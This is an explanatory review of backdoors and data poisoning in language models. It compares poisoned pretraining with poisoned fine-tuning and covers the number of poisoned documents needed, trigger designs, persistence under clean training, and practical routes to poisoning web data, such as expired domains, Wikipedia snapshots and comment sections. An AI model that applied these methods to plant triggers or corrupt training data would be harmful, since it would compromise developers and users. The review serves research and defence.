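# Backdoors in language models: poisoned pretraining compared with fine-tuning

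## What a backdoor is and when in training it can be planted

A backdoor in a language model is a learned behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger, which can be a string or some other feature of the text. The triggered behaviour could be producing gibberish, changing language or issuing a harmful command. On all other inputs the model behaves normally. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes a backdoor as a conditional instruction that the model has learned. The instruction is stored in the weights, the numbers that training adjusts, so there is no malicious program for a virus scanner to find.

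Most backdoors in the research literature come from data poisoning, in which an attacker plants a behaviour by adding chosen documents or examples to the training data, without altering the model directly. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) give a harmless example. They took ordinary documents, inserted a nonsense phrase of three Latin-looking words at a random point in each, and replaced the next 300 tokens (words or pieces of words) with a German translation. A model trained on these documents along with clean ones makes fewer prediction errors if it switches to German after the phrase and stays in English everywhere else, so it learns to do so.

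Data poisoning can change a model's behavior without planting a backdoor. In one experiment in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, by Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024), the poison taught models to prefer one product over another without any trigger, so the bias reached anyone who asked about the product. A survey by Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models*, treats any conditional pattern as a trigger, not only an odd-looking string, and lists long templates, topics and cues in another language among the triggers researchers have used. An attacker who relies on a rare string has to get it into the model's input, for example through a web page that the model will read. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, by Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), also tested an ordinary kind of trigger, file paths that contain a certain company's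 name, which the victim's own computer can supply without the attacker's help.

An attacker can plant a backdoor in a model during pretraining, by poisoning the web text it learns from, or add one later by fine-tuning. The two methods may differ in how much poisoned data they need, how later training on clean data affects the backdoor, and how the network implements the backdoor.

### The stages of training

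Pretraining comes first and takes longest. The developer starts from random weights and trains the model to predict the next token in a very large text corpus, most of it scraped from the web. A common rule of thumb, called Chinchilla-optimal training, is to use about 20 tokens per weight, or about 260 billion tokens for a model with 13 billion weights. The result is a base model, which continues text fluently but does not consistently answer questions or refuse requests.

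All later stages are called post-training. The first is usually supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model trains on example prompts with desired answers. During SFT the model also learns the chat template, the fixed layout that marks where a user's message ends and the assistant's reply begins. Many pipelines then use direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the model on pairs of answers to the same prompt and makes the preferred answer more likely relative to the other. In reinforcement learning, the model generates answers, a program or another model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Safety training is post-training meant to make the model refuse harmful requests and behave well, and it can use any of these methods.

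Li and colleagues use "fine-tuning" broadly to mean any updating of weights that adapts a pretrained model, whether the original developer does it or a customer who later downloads the model.

Hu and colleagues ran the whole training sequence. They pretrained models of up to 4 billion weights on 100 billion tokens of web text, then applied SFT on instructions, reasoning problems, terminal commands and safety examples, then DPO on safety preferences, and finally reinforcement learning on command-line tasks whose outcome a program could check. Only the pretraining text contained poison. To study poisoned fine-tuning, Souly and colleagues started with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which Meta had already trained as an assistant, and mixed poisoned examples into a further round of SFT. These two kinds of experiment differ in much more than when the poison was added, and at least four of the differences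 could affect the result.

### What changes between an early and a late poison

Poisoned pretraining text and poisoned fine-tuning text differ in format. A poisoned web page is running text, and its author does not know which chat template the developer will later choose. Whatever the model learns from the page has to carry over to a layout it has not yet seen. Zhang and colleagues therefore wrote their poison as chats in the templates of five existing models, none of which matched the one they used in post-training. Hu and colleagues did the same with 32 templates. They also compared this demonstration-based poison, which shows a conversation where the behaviour follows the trigger, with declaration-based poison, which states in ordinary prose, such as a changelog or a forum answer, that the trigger goes with the behaviour. Declarations worked better in most of their configurations, and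 they contain no chat markers for a data filter to look for. Poisoning a fine-tuning set is easier, because the examples already have the prompt-and-answer form in which people will use the model.

The learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the weights, also changes over the course of training. It can greatly affect the dose (the absolute amount of poison) needed to plant a backdoor. Souly and colleagues taught the German switch to OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo with fine-tuning sets of 1,000 examples. To make the model switch on more than 80% of triggered prompts, they needed 20 poisoned examples at the highest learning rate they tried and 90 at a rate sixteen times lower. A dose measured in fine-tuning therefore depends partly on the settings of that run.

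In a pretraining test, the researchers could hold the learning rate constant. They took three saved checkpoints of Pythia-6.9B, an open model, from 35,000, 71,000 and 142,000 batches into a run of 143,000, and trained each on batches made up entirely of poisoned examples. All three switched languages reliably after about four such batches, so at a fixed learning rate, the amount of clean text the model had already been trained on made little difference. The number of batches needed stayed roughly the same with Pythia's original learning rates, which change during training, though the results at the earliest checkpoint were noisier.

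Pretraining updates every weight in the model. Fine-tuning can do so too, but many people use a cheaper method called low-rank adaptation, or LoRA. It freezes each large weight matrix W and trains two thin matrices, B and A, whose product is added on top:

W′ = W + BA

Low-rank fine-tuning of a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix at rank 16 trains about 131,000 added numbers instead of the matrix's 16.8 million, less than 1%. A backdoor learned this way has to fit into those added numbers. Souly and colleagues think OpenAI's fine-tuning service very likely worked like this, and they mention it when discussing why a little clean training weakened their GPT-3.5-turbo backdoor so much. OpenAI has not published the details, so this is a guess. If it is right, some apparent differences between pretraining and fine-tuning are actually differences between full and low-rank training.

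Finally, the two routes differ in how much clean training follows the poison. Poison scattered through a pretraining corpus is followed by the rest of pretraining and all of post-training, whereas poison in the last fine-tuning run may be followed by no further training. When Souly and colleagues trained Llama on the poisoned examples first and then on 100,000 clean ones, the backdoor almost stopped working. But the Pythia backdoor, planted with five poisoned batches close to the end of pretraining, faded slowly under further clean pretraining, roughly with the logarithm of the number of steps. The two cases differ in model, behaviour and type of clean data, so they do not show which route gives the more durable backdoor.

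### How researchers measure a backdoor

The main measure is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of inputs containing the trigger that produce the triggered behaviour. For the language switch, the ASR is the percentage of prompts containing the trigger phrase that get a German continuation.

An ASR is hard to interpret without the number of attempts. Hu and colleagues report Pass@32, the share of prompts on which the behaviour appears at least once in 32 attempts. They chose it because an agent in daily use will meet the trigger many times and the attacker needs only one success. Pass@1, the rate for a single attempt, can be much lower. If a model misbehaved on 8% of attempts, independently and at the same rate on every prompt, its Pass@32 would be 1 − 0.92³², or about 93%.

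Two further measures show how selective the backdoor is. Clean accuracy is the share of inputs without the trigger on which the model behaves normally. Near-trigger accuracy is the same share for inputs with a similar but wrong trigger, such as another nonsense phrase. A model that answers in German after any Latin-looking words has a high ASR but poor near-trigger accuracy, and someone is more likely to discover its backdoor by accident. In Souly and colleagues' Pythia tests, near-trigger accuracy dropped somewhat during poisoning and then recovered quickly under clean training, while the ASR declined only slowly. Clean training therefore made the backdoor more precise for a time, and harder to discover by accident.

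Gibberish needs a different yardstick. Perplexity measures how improbable a text is according to a language model:

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) Σ log pᵢ)

where N is the number of tokens and pᵢ is the probability that the model gave to token i. A perplexity of 100 means, loosely, that the typical token had a 1% chance. Souly and colleagues compared the average perplexity of a model's output with and without the trigger and counted an increase of more than 50 as a successful attack. Zhang and colleagues instead called a single response gibberish if its perplexity exceeded 100 according to a separate model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and reported the share of such responses. The first figure is a size of change and the second a percentage of answers, so the two cannot go side by side in a table.

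Some backdoor behaviours cannot be measured until late in training. Suppose the poison is meant to make a model comply with harmful requests when it sees the trigger. A base model given the opening of a harmful text will usually continue it with or without the trigger, because it has only learned to continue text. The trigger makes a difference only after safety training has taught the model to refuse. Souly and colleagues say they studied the German switch in pretraining for this reason. An unprompted change of language is abnormal at every stage, so they could track it from batch to batch. Gibberish output has the same advantage. The most detailed evidence on how backdoors form during pretraining therefore concerns behaviours that safety training does not target, and it may not apply to behaviours that safety training does target.

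The chat template can also hide a backdoor from testers. In the experiment by Hu and colleagues, the ASR was low after pretraining because the base model had not yet learned the format of the test prompts, and it rose only after clean SFT on that format. Someone who tested only the base model might have judged it safe. Ordinary capability tests would not have revealed the backdoor either, since the 4-billion-weight models averaged 58.5% on standard benchmarks with poison and 58.3% without it.

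### Removal and suppression

A low attack success rate (ASR) does not prove that a model is clean, whether it is measured before or after post-training. Clean training can remove a backdoor, so that bringing it back takes as much training as planting it in a clean model. It can also merely suppress the backdoor, which then no longer shows but is still in the weights and returns easily. The ASR may be zero in both cases. The difference is serious for a developer who releases the weights, because a suppressed backdoor could come back when a customer fine-tunes the model for an unrelated purpose.

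Most published results on persistence do not distinguish removing a backdoor from suppressing it. Zhang and colleagues call an attack persistent if it has a measurable effect after SFT and DPO compared with unpoisoned models, which tests only behaviour. As a stand-in for safety training, Souly and colleagues taught backdoored models to answer German questions in English. A hundred such examples cut the attack success rate for GPT-3.5-turbo to below 30%, and a larger set brought the rate for Pythia close to zero. They also say that clean fine-tuning eventually "removes" the Llama backdoor. Under the stricter definition of removal used here, the evidence shows that the backdoor stopped affecting the model's behaviour, but leaves open whether any of it remained.

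A relearning test can distinguish a backdoor that was removed from one that was only suppressed. The experimenter trains the cleaned model on a few poisoned examples, does the same to a model that never had the backdoor, and compares how many examples each needs to reach a given attack success rate (ASR). Equal numbers suggest that the backdoor was removed. If the cleaned model needs far fewer examples, the backdoor was only suppressed, and if it needs somewhat fewer, part of the backdoor survived.

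The comparison model needs the same clean training. In the Llama experiments, planting a backdoor took more poisoned examples after 10,000 clean examples than after 1,000, apparently because the clean training had made the behaviour harder to learn. Souly and colleagues say they have no good explanation for this effect. An experimenter who ignored it could conclude that a backdoor had disappeared when clean training had only made the behaviour harder to learn.

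### Who can reach each stage

Anyone who can publish on the web has some chance of reaching pretraining data. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) measured how much data an attacker could poison by two methods. The first is to buy expired domains. Some datasets are lists of web addresses that each user downloads afresh, so whoever buys an expired domain on the list controls what later users receive from it. For $60, the researchers could have controlled 0.01% of either of two large collections of captioned images. The second method is to edit Wikipedia just before it publishes a snapshot, which it does on a predictable schedule. The snapshot keeps the malicious edit even if editors revert the page soon afterwards. The researchers estimated that an attacker could poison 6.5% of English Wikipedia's articles "absent any other defensive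 measures". They did not test this by making edits, and blocked accounts and rate limits would lower the figure.

Wikipedia is also a small part of pretraining data, making up 0.067% of the documents in one recent open corpus. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) looked instead at public comment sections across the web. They found comments on 3.4% of 181,857 pages sampled from Common Crawl, the archive from which most open corpora derive. In a simulation, 71.9% of the comments they inserted survived the conversion of web pages to plain text, and 5.5% of the pages with surviving comments then passed the language and quality filters. Multiplying these three rates gives a chance of about 0.13% that poison aimed at a random page ends up in the training set. An attacker would have to try roughly 190,000 pages to insert 250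 poisoned documents, the number that Souly and colleagues found sufficient in pretraining. That is feasible with automated commenting.

That estimate is based on one open filtering pipeline and was not tested with live postings, and many sites have spam protection that is not visible in the archived page. Whether poison survives also depends on its type. Some developers have a model rewrite web text before training on it, and when Graf and colleagues tried this, the rewriting removed gibberish poison but left about two-thirds of the planted claims about products and companies intact. Inclusion in the training data also does not guarantee a lasting effect. In their largest model, triggerless poison at 0.1% of tokens shifted preferences between companies by 19 percentage points after pretraining, but by less than 3 after clean SFT.

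Post-training data is harder for an outsider to reach. Zhang and colleagues point out that developers usually keep it private and check much of it by hand. For these reasons, they question whether an outsider could carry out the attack in the 2024 *Sleeper Agents* experiments, which planted backdoors by fine-tuning on a large amount of malicious data. Contractors who write examples for a developer might be able to plant a backdoor, though Souly and colleagues note that the practicality of this is less well studied. The page counts and dollar figures available for web data have no equivalent for post-training data.

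The risk is different for anyone who builds on other people's models and data. Li and colleagues distinguish four kinds of access to fine-tuning: to the training data, to the weights, to adapters that people share online, and to a commercial fine-tuning interface. A supplier of datasets or checkpoints already has one of the first two. Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues (2026) warn in *Trained to betray* that poisoned datasets and checkpoints can both let an attacker run code on a user's machine. A supplier of checkpoints may not even need poisoned data. Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026) reports that editing fewer than ten neurons can put a backdoor in a capable agent, although frontier AI agents spotted the anomalous edits.

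## Pretraining from scratch: how many poisoned documents are enough

How much web text an attacker has to poison depends on whether the number of poisoned documents must grow with the model. Earlier work on pretraining usually assumed that the attacker controlled a fixed percentage of the training data. Zhang and colleagues, for example, used 0.1%. On that assumption, large models are hard to poison because developers train them on more text. For a model with 600 million weights trained on 12 billion tokens, 0.1% is about 7,000 documents of 1,680 tokens each, compared with about 155,000 for a model with 13 billion weights trained on 260 billion tokens. Souly and colleagues tested the assumption by keeping the number of poisoned documents fixed while the models and their training data grew.

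### The 72-model experiment

The researchers pretrained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion weights from scratch, each on about 20 tokens per weight. They also trained the two smaller models on half and on twice that amount of text, which makes eight combinations of model and corpus. They tested each combination with 100, 250 and 500 poisoned documents, placed at random positions in the corpus. They trained each of these 24 set-ups with three random seeds, for 72 models in all.

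The trigger was meant to make the model produce gibberish. Each poisoned document contained a passage of ordinary text, then the trigger, then several hundred random tokens. To test a model, the researchers gave it the openings of 300 held-out texts, with and without the trigger appended.

The attack failed at every model size with 100 poisoned documents and succeeded at every size with 250 or 500. In all the successful set-ups, the trigger raised the output's perplexity by more than 200 by the end of training, far above the success threshold of 50.

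Anthropic, which carried out the study with the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, also published the learning curves. In the runs with 250 documents, the trigger had little effect for the first 45% of training. The 2-billion-weight model then began to respond to it, followed by the two largest models at 55 to 60% and the smallest at about 75%. The smallest also showed the weakest final effect, a rise of about 240, compared with 400 or more for the others. With 500 documents, all four models began to respond roughly a quarter of the way through training and finished close together, with rises between about 355 and 460.

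The poison was spread evenly through training, so these percentages can be converted into document counts: 45% of 250 is about 110, 75% of 250 is about 190, and a quarter of 500 is 125. The model therefore learned the backdoor after somewhere between 100 and 200 poisoned documents, and a run with only 100 ends just before that point. Of the three numbers tried, 250 was the smallest that worked, but the true minimum for this behaviour is probably lower. Peinemann, Arnold and colleagues (2025) proved in *Non-omniscient backdoor injection with one poison sample* that a single sample can be enough in far simpler models, namely linear regression, linear classification and two-layer neural networks.

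The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them contain 250 × 1,680 = 420,000 tokens. Dividing by the size of each corpus gives the poisoning rate:

| Model | Training tokens | Poisoning rate with 250 documents | Documents needed for a rate of 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million weights | 12 billion | 0.0035% | 7,100 |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.001% | 23,800 |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | 83,300 |
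| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | 154,800 |

About one in 619,000 of the largest model's training tokens was poisoned. If it had needed the same share of poisoned tokens that was enough for the smallest model, 0.0035%, it would have taken about 5,400 poisoned documents.

One weakness of the comparison across the four sizes is that the corpus grows with the model. Larger models learn more from each example, as Souly and colleagues point out, so faster learning could hide a real dilution by clean text. Two other comparisons in the same experiment hold the model constant. The 600-million-weight model was trained on 6, 12 or 24 billion tokens, and the backdoor appeared after roughly 150 to 250 poisoned documents each time. In the 2-billion-weight model, trained on 20, 40 or 80 billion tokens, it appeared after 100 to 200.

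A 13-billion-weight model that gets 500 poisoned documents in total has read about 65 billion tokens by the 125th, while one that gets 250 has read about 130 billion. The two curves still rise at nearly the same number of poisoned documents. Diluting the poison by a factor of two to four thus had little effect among models of the same size. The evidence for the full twentyfold range still comes from models that also differ in size.

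### Documents or tokens

The experiment did not vary document length, so it does not show whether the backdoor requires 250 documents or 420,000 tokens of poison. The difference matters to an attacker who controls only a few pages. Anthropic remarks that someone who could guarantee the inclusion of one poisoned page "could always simply make the webpage bigger", which assumes that one long document can replace many shorter ones.

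The Alan Turing Institute's *Replication Guide* repeats the gibberish attack on a model with 190 million weights, using the open OLMo 3 design and 3.8 billion tokens, again 20 per weight. With 250 poisoned documents, the trigger raised perplexity from 50 to 966, compared with a rise of less than 9 in a clean model. The guide also lists a separate run that passes once through the poisoned documents alone, in 46 steps of 4,096 tokens. That is about 188,000 tokens, or 750 per document, less than half the average in the original study. The attack still worked, which fits the idea that the number of documents matters more than the number of tokens, but the model was also smaller than those in the original study, and the guide reports only one run of each kind. The institute took part in the original study too, so the replication is not independent.

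In that separate run, the institute also trained its finished clean model on the same 250 documents all at once, with no clean text in between. The trigger raised perplexity by about 81,000, which the guide describes as a much stronger backdoor. But perplexity without the trigger also rose, from 49 in the clean model to 12,668. The model had more or less lost the ability to write normal text, with or without the trigger, so an ordinary user would have noticed at once. When the documents were scattered through pretraining, perplexity on ordinary prompts stayed at 50. Mixing in clean text kept the behaviour dependent on the trigger, and poison in a web corpus is already mixed with clean text.

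### How the packing of poison changes the dose

Full pretraining runs are expensive, so Souly and colleagues studied the mixing of poisoned and clean text by resuming the original training of Pythia-6.9B and adding poisoned text. They could do this because Pythia's developers had published checkpoints together with the state of the optimiser, the algorithm that adjusts the weights. The triggered behaviour was the switch to German, which, unlike gibberish, requires the model to keep writing sensible text.

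One set of runs resumed from the midpoint of training and continued for 300 batches of 1,024 samples each, with poisoning rates from 0.1% to 5%. A full run included about 300 poisoned samples at the lowest rate and 15,000 at the highest. Models trained on equal numbers of poisoned samples had similar attack success rates, even though those with lower poisoning rates had by then trained on far more clean text.

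A second set of runs varied the share of poisoned samples in each poisoned batch (10%, 25% or 50%) and how often such a batch appeared (every step, every second step or every fifth step). For a given share, the frequency of poisoned batches made almost no difference to the number of poisoned samples the models needed. The models needed more poisoned samples in total when each poisoned batch contained a higher share of them.

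Souly and colleagues suggest that the model has to take a certain number of sequential gradient steps on poisoned data. In each step, the optimiser averages over a whole batch and adjusts the weights once. Five hundred poisoned samples therefore lead to one adjustment if they are all in the same batch, and to five if they are spread over five batches. If the model needs several successive adjustments to learn the behaviour, packing many poisoned samples into each batch wastes some of them. Their curves fit this account fairly well. At higher densities the models needed slightly fewer steps but more samples, so the number of steps was closer to constant than the number of samples. They present this explanation as a hypothesis and leave testing it to future work.

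The checkpoint experiment described in the previous section is the extreme case, because its batches contained only poisoned samples. About four batches, or 4 × 1,024 = 4,096 samples, were enough at each checkpoint, even though the model had been trained on about 73 billion tokens by the earliest checkpoint and about 298 billion by the latest (at Pythia's 2,048 tokens per sample).

But 4,096 samples is also 16 times the 250 documents that sufficed in the from-scratch runs. Some of that gap may come from the different behaviour and the different measure of success. However, tighter packing also raised the number of poisoned samples needed in the density runs, which used one behaviour and one model throughout. The number an attacker needs therefore stays roughly constant as the amount of clean data changes, but it depends on how the poisoned samples are packed.

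How poisoned documents are packed into batches hardly matters when they arrive from the web, because they rarely share a batch. If the 13-billion-weight model had trained on batches as large as Pythia's, its 260 billion tokens would have filled about 124,000 batches, and 250 poisoned documents would have averaged about one per 500 batches. Nearly every poisoned document would then have been the only one in its gradient step, which is the most efficient arrangement on this hypothesis. But Pythia learned to switch languages after four steps on pure poison, while the from-scratch models needed more than a hundred steps with one poisoned document each to learn gibberish. Unless the two behaviours differ enormously in difficulty, the amount of poison in each step must matter too, not just the number of steps.

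Souly and colleagues also searched automatically for a formula that fits the Pythia results and arrived at

ASR = 0.0047^(0.37^β)

The formula does not include the size of the clean dataset. The paper defines β as the number of poisoned samples, but the formula's values match the experiments only if β counts fully poisoned batches. With β counted this way, the formula gives a success rate of 14% after one batch, 48% after two, 76% after three and 90% after four. The paper warns that many other formulas could fit the same points and that the result depends on which mathematical operations the search is allowed to use. Although the formula summarizes these runs compactly, it is a poor basis for predicting larger ones.

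### Effects that do depend on the share

Clean text does dilute some other things a model learns from its training data. In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) inserted book passages, biographies and test questions into the corpora of models with 1 and 8 billion weights, repeating each text up to 256 times. They trained both sizes on 100 billion and on 500 billion tokens. Models trained on the larger corpus memorised a text less well, even when it appeared the same number of times. Wei and colleagues therefore recommend diluting sensitive data with more clean text, but this would do little against the gibberish backdoor.

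The range of corpus sizes can't explain the difference, since Wei and colleagues varied the corpus by a factor of five and Souly and colleagues by a factor of four within one model size. The difference may lie in what the model has to learn. Memorising a biography means storing many particular facts in weights that related text keeps adjusting. A backdoor is a single rule illustrated by hundreds of different documents, and clean text almost never contains the trigger, so training on it should do little to change the rule. This explanation is a guess, and it cannot be complete, because further clean training does weaken some backdoors.

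Poison without a trigger is a useful test because clean text then also affects the behaviour. Graf and colleagues planted comments that favour one company over a competitor in the training data of five models, from 65 million to 1.3 billion weights, each trained on about 40 tokens per weight. They report results by poisoning rate. At 0.001% of tokens, the poison shifted the smallest model's preferences by 3.0 percentage points after pretraining and the largest model's by 11.2. At that rate, however, the largest model's corpus contained 20 times as much poison as the smallest's, so the bigger shift may not mean that larger models are more susceptible.

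Converting the rates into absolute doses removes much of the difference. At 0.01%, the smallest model was trained on about 260,000 poisoned tokens and shifted by 9.5 points. At 0.001%, the model with 709 million weights was trained on about 284,000 and shifted by 11.1 points, although its corpus was 11 times as large. Other pairs match less well. About 600,000 poisoned tokens shifted a model with 150 million weights by 16.0 points, while 520,000 shifted the largest model by only 11.2. The absolute dose predicts the shift better than the rate does, although a larger corpus may also dilute the effect somewhat.

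The share does govern the general damage that poison does to a model. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, corrupted a controlled fraction ε of the training tokens and compared each poisoned model with a clean one of the same size and training. They measured the relative increase in perplexity on clean text:

Δ = (perplexity of the poisoned model ÷ perplexity of the clean model) − 1

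The increase roughly followed a power law, Δ ≈ C·ε^a, with a non-integer exponent a that changed with model size and training time.

Halder and colleagues show that damage can grow as a fractional power of the poisoned share, ε, in a solvable regression model whose data have a heavy tail, meaning that rare, extreme examples carry much of the signal. If the chance of an example larger than t falls as t^(−q), the exponent is q/(q+2) when the number of parameters grows in proportion to the data, and 2 − 2/q when data are plentiful. For q = 4 these are about 0.67 and 1.5. In a smooth problem the exponent would be 2, because a small share of poison moves the trained weights by a distance proportional to ε, and the loss grows with the square of the distance from the clean model, which sits at a minimum. A fractional exponent therefore requires something in the problem to be less smooth. Halder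 and colleagues call the same explanation for language models "a modeling hypothesis".

They used larger shares of poison than backdoor studies do and did not measure the success of any attack. As a developer adds clean text for a model of a given size, a fixed set of poisoned documents does less general damage, which makes the poison harder for defenders to notice from the model's overall quality. But the backdoor did not get weaker in the experiments of Souly and colleagues.

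### A trigger that never appears in the corpus

All the backdoor poison described so far contains the trigger, so a developer who guessed the trigger could search the corpus for it. *Winter Soldier* (Bouaziz, Usunier and colleagues, 2025) showed that a model can learn a response to a trigger that occurs nowhere in its training data. The method was meant to protect datasets. A dataset's owner plants a secret, made up of a long prompt of random tokens and a short random response, and can later test whether someone else's model has learned it. A model that was not trained on the dataset has almost no chance of responding correctly.

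The method rests on the fact that a training text affects a model only through its gradient, the direction in which it pushes the weights. Bouaziz and colleagues first trained a language model of their own and computed the push that the secret itself would give. They then searched for different texts that push the weights in nearly the same direction, by maximising

cos(g_secret, g_poison)

where g_secret is the gradient from learning the secret response to the secret prompt and g_poison is the gradient from learning the candidate text. A value of 1 would mean that the two directions are identical. The texts that come out of this search read like jumbled English, and the secret sequence does not appear in them.

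To test whether the poison works on models other than the one that produced it, the researchers trained new models from different random starting weights. The models had 135 million, 360 million and 1.4 billion weights and were trained on 5 to 10 billion tokens. In one test on the 360-million-weight model, with four secrets, poison made up 0.003% of the training tokens, or about 150,000 tokens. The researchers gave the model each secret prompt and checked whether the correct response was among up to 20 of its most likely next tokens. With this vocabulary, a given token makes the top 20 by chance about once in 2,500 attempts. An unpoisoned model would have matched the results with a probability of about 10⁻¹⁴.

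A cruder method, which put individual tokens from the prompt and the response together in random text, did no better than a probability of 10⁻⁴. The poison therefore taught the model more than which words go together. Placing the secret itself in the corpus worked best, as expected. Larger models also learned the secrets more readily. With four secrets and five-token responses, the corresponding probability for the 1.4-billion-weight model was about 10⁻⁵⁵.

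These probabilities are evidence that the model learned something about the secret, but they don't measure how often an attack succeeds. A token can be among the 20 most likely and still rarely appear in the output, although the model does give the secret response in the examples that Bouaziz and colleagues print. They varied the share of poison but did not test a fixed amount in corpora of different sizes, so their work neither supports nor contradicts the claim that a fixed amount is enough regardless of corpus size.

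This attack is much harder to carry out than writing 250 web pages. The attacker has to know the victim model's architecture and its tokeniser, the program that divides text into tokens, and must train a language model to craft the poison. The attacker doesn't need to know the model's exact size, because poison crafted on one size also worked on the others. The jumbled texts are also easy to filter, because a standard quality classifier labelled every one of them as low quality. Still, the work shows that searching a corpus for a suspected trigger and finding nothing does not prove the corpus is safe.

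### Larger models and harder behaviours

The largest model in the 72-model experiment had 13 billion weights, and none was trained on more than 40 tokens per weight. Commercial developers use far more. Wei and colleagues mention that Meta trained its Llama 3 models on 15 trillion tokens, which is almost 1,900 tokens per weight for the version with 8 billion weights. In a corpus of that size, 250 poisoned documents would make up one token in 36 million, a share nearly 60 times smaller than the smallest that Souly and colleagues tested. The number of poisoned documents needed stayed roughly constant as the corpus grew about twentyfold, and it may well stay constant in larger corpora, but the experiment did not test corpora this large or this many tokens per weight.

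The behaviours were also easy ones. To produce gibberish, a model only has to stop predicting text normally after the trigger, and a model trained on web text can already switch languages. Anthropic says it is unclear whether the same pattern holds for backdoors that insert flaws into code or get around safety training, which earlier work found harder to plant. In the agent experiment by Hu and colleagues, 250 documents produced no malicious commands at any of three model sizes. However, those documents were only about 200 tokens long and the test came after post-training, so the difficulty of the behaviour is just one of several possible reasons. *SilentCall* (2026) reports that when a hidden tool call was planted by fine-tuning, the number of examples again mattered more than their share of the data, but no run with fewer than 750 examples succeeded.

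Even if the number of poisoned documents needed doesn't grow with the corpus, it may not be small. A harder behaviour could require thousands, regardless of corpus size. Souly and colleagues found the figure of 250 for one kind of gibberish backdoor in base models, before any post-training.

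## Fine-tuning: how many poisoned examples are enough

Many fine-tuning sets hold only a few thousand examples, so a few dozen poisoned ones make up a noticeable share. Researchers cannot tell from a single set whether the result depends on the number of poisoned examples or on their share. To separate the two, they have to vary the amount of clean data while keeping the poisoned examples fixed, and the early fine-tuning studies did not do this.

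### Early results with about a hundred examples

In *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning*, Wan, Wallace and colleagues (2023) trained T5 models with 770 million to 11 billion weights on about 5,000 examples from ten sentiment and toxicity datasets. They tried to make the models call any text positive if it mentioned a certain film character. After training with 100 falsely labeled poisoned examples, a model with 3 billion weights misjudged 92.8% of negative texts containing the name, on tasks that were not in its training data. When the poisoned examples had correct labels, so that a person checking the data would find nothing wrong, the error rate was 55.6% with 100 examples and 77.6% with 400.

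The effect of model size depended on the attack. In the sentiment attack, the 3-billion-weight model made more than twice as many errors as the smallest one. In a second attack, meant to make models fail at any task when the name appeared, the smallest model lost 36.9 points on held-out tasks and the largest lost 25.0. The damage from this second attack also depended on how many training tasks contained poisoned examples. When Wan and colleagues put 756 poisoned examples into two tasks, the models lost 10.6 points, only slightly more than the 8.1 lost by an unpoisoned model. When they spread the same number over 36 tasks, the models lost more than 42 points.

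Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*, studied model size more systematically. They fine-tuned 24 open models from eight families, with 1.5 to 72 billion weights, on 5,000 examples, of which 25 to 100 were poisoned. Larger models generally learned faster than smaller ones to answer harmful questions and to show political bias. Only one of the three datasets planted a backdoor, training models to write insecure code when the prompt gave a certain year. Larger models also tended to learn this backdoor faster, but the trend was not statistically significant after five passes through the data (p = 0.13). In the Gemma 2 family, larger versions learned less from the poison, and when that family was excluded, the trend for the code backdoor was significant too. Because every dataset had 5,000 examples, the number and the share of poisoned examples always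 rose together.

### Varying the clean data a hundredfold

Souly and colleagues separated the two. They started with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which already refuses most harmful requests, and taught it to comply when the trigger followed the request. Each training set combined ordinary instructions with helpful answers, harmful requests with refusals, and harmful requests with the trigger and a harmful answer. They trained the model on the data once, in batches of 32 at a constant learning rate. They repeated each setting five times and reported the median.

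The researchers varied the total number of fine-tuning examples from 1,000 to 100,000, which made little difference to the attack success rate (ASR) for a given number of poisoned examples. The models also kept refusing when the trigger was absent. The researchers looked more closely at one model trained on 1,000 examples, 100 of them poisoned. It complied with 96% of triggered requests, while its clean accuracy was 100% and its near-trigger accuracy was 93%. Its score on a test of easy science questions fell from 95% to 75%, but a model fine-tuned without poison fell further, to 50%, so the damage came from the fine-tuning data in general and would not have helped anyone find the backdoor.

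The clean data that grew a hundredfold consisted of ordinary instructions. The refusals, which are the clean examples most similar to the poisoned ones, always equaled them in number. The experiment therefore does not show how many poisoned examples an attacker would need if the developer trained on far more refusals, as thorough safety training might involve.

Souly and colleagues also fine-tuned GPT-3.5-turbo through OpenAI's commercial service, and the amount of clean data again mattered little. The model needed more poisoned examples than Llama to comply with harmful requests. The researchers could not tell why because they lacked details of OpenAI's training method.

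The figures are more exact for a second task, in which GPT-3.5-turbo learned to answer in German after the trigger. With fine-tuning sets of 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 examples, the attack success rate passed 80% at between 50 and 90 poisoned examples. That is 5 to 9% of the smallest set and less than 0.1% of the largest. The evidence for the largest set is limited because cost kept most settings to a single run.

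### A formula for the Llama results

Souly and colleagues fitted a curve to the Llama results:

ASR = 0.86 · n^(−0.86^b)

Here n is the total number of examples and b is the number of poisoned ones. Without poison, b is 0, the exponent is −1, and the formula gives 0.86/n, which is practically zero. Each additional poisoned example moves the exponent 14% closer to zero. As b grows, the power of n therefore approaches 1, and the ASR approaches a ceiling of 86%.

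With 20 poisoned examples, the exponent is −0.86²⁰, or about −0.049. The formula gives an attack success rate (ASR) of 0.86 × 1,000^(−0.049), or about 61%, for the smallest set and 0.86 × 100,000^(−0.049), or about 49%, for the largest. With 50 poisoned examples, the exponent is about −0.0005, and the ASR is about 86% at both sizes. More clean data therefore weakens the attack somewhat when there are few poisoned examples, but has almost no effect when there are more.

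The formula also gives the number of extra poisoned examples needed to offset the dilution. To keep the ASR constant, 0.86^b × ln n must stay constant. When n grows from 1,000 to 100,000, ln n grows by a factor of 5/3, so b must rise by ln(5/3) ÷ 0.151, or about 3.4. The attacker therefore needs only three or four more poisoned examples for a dataset 100 times larger.

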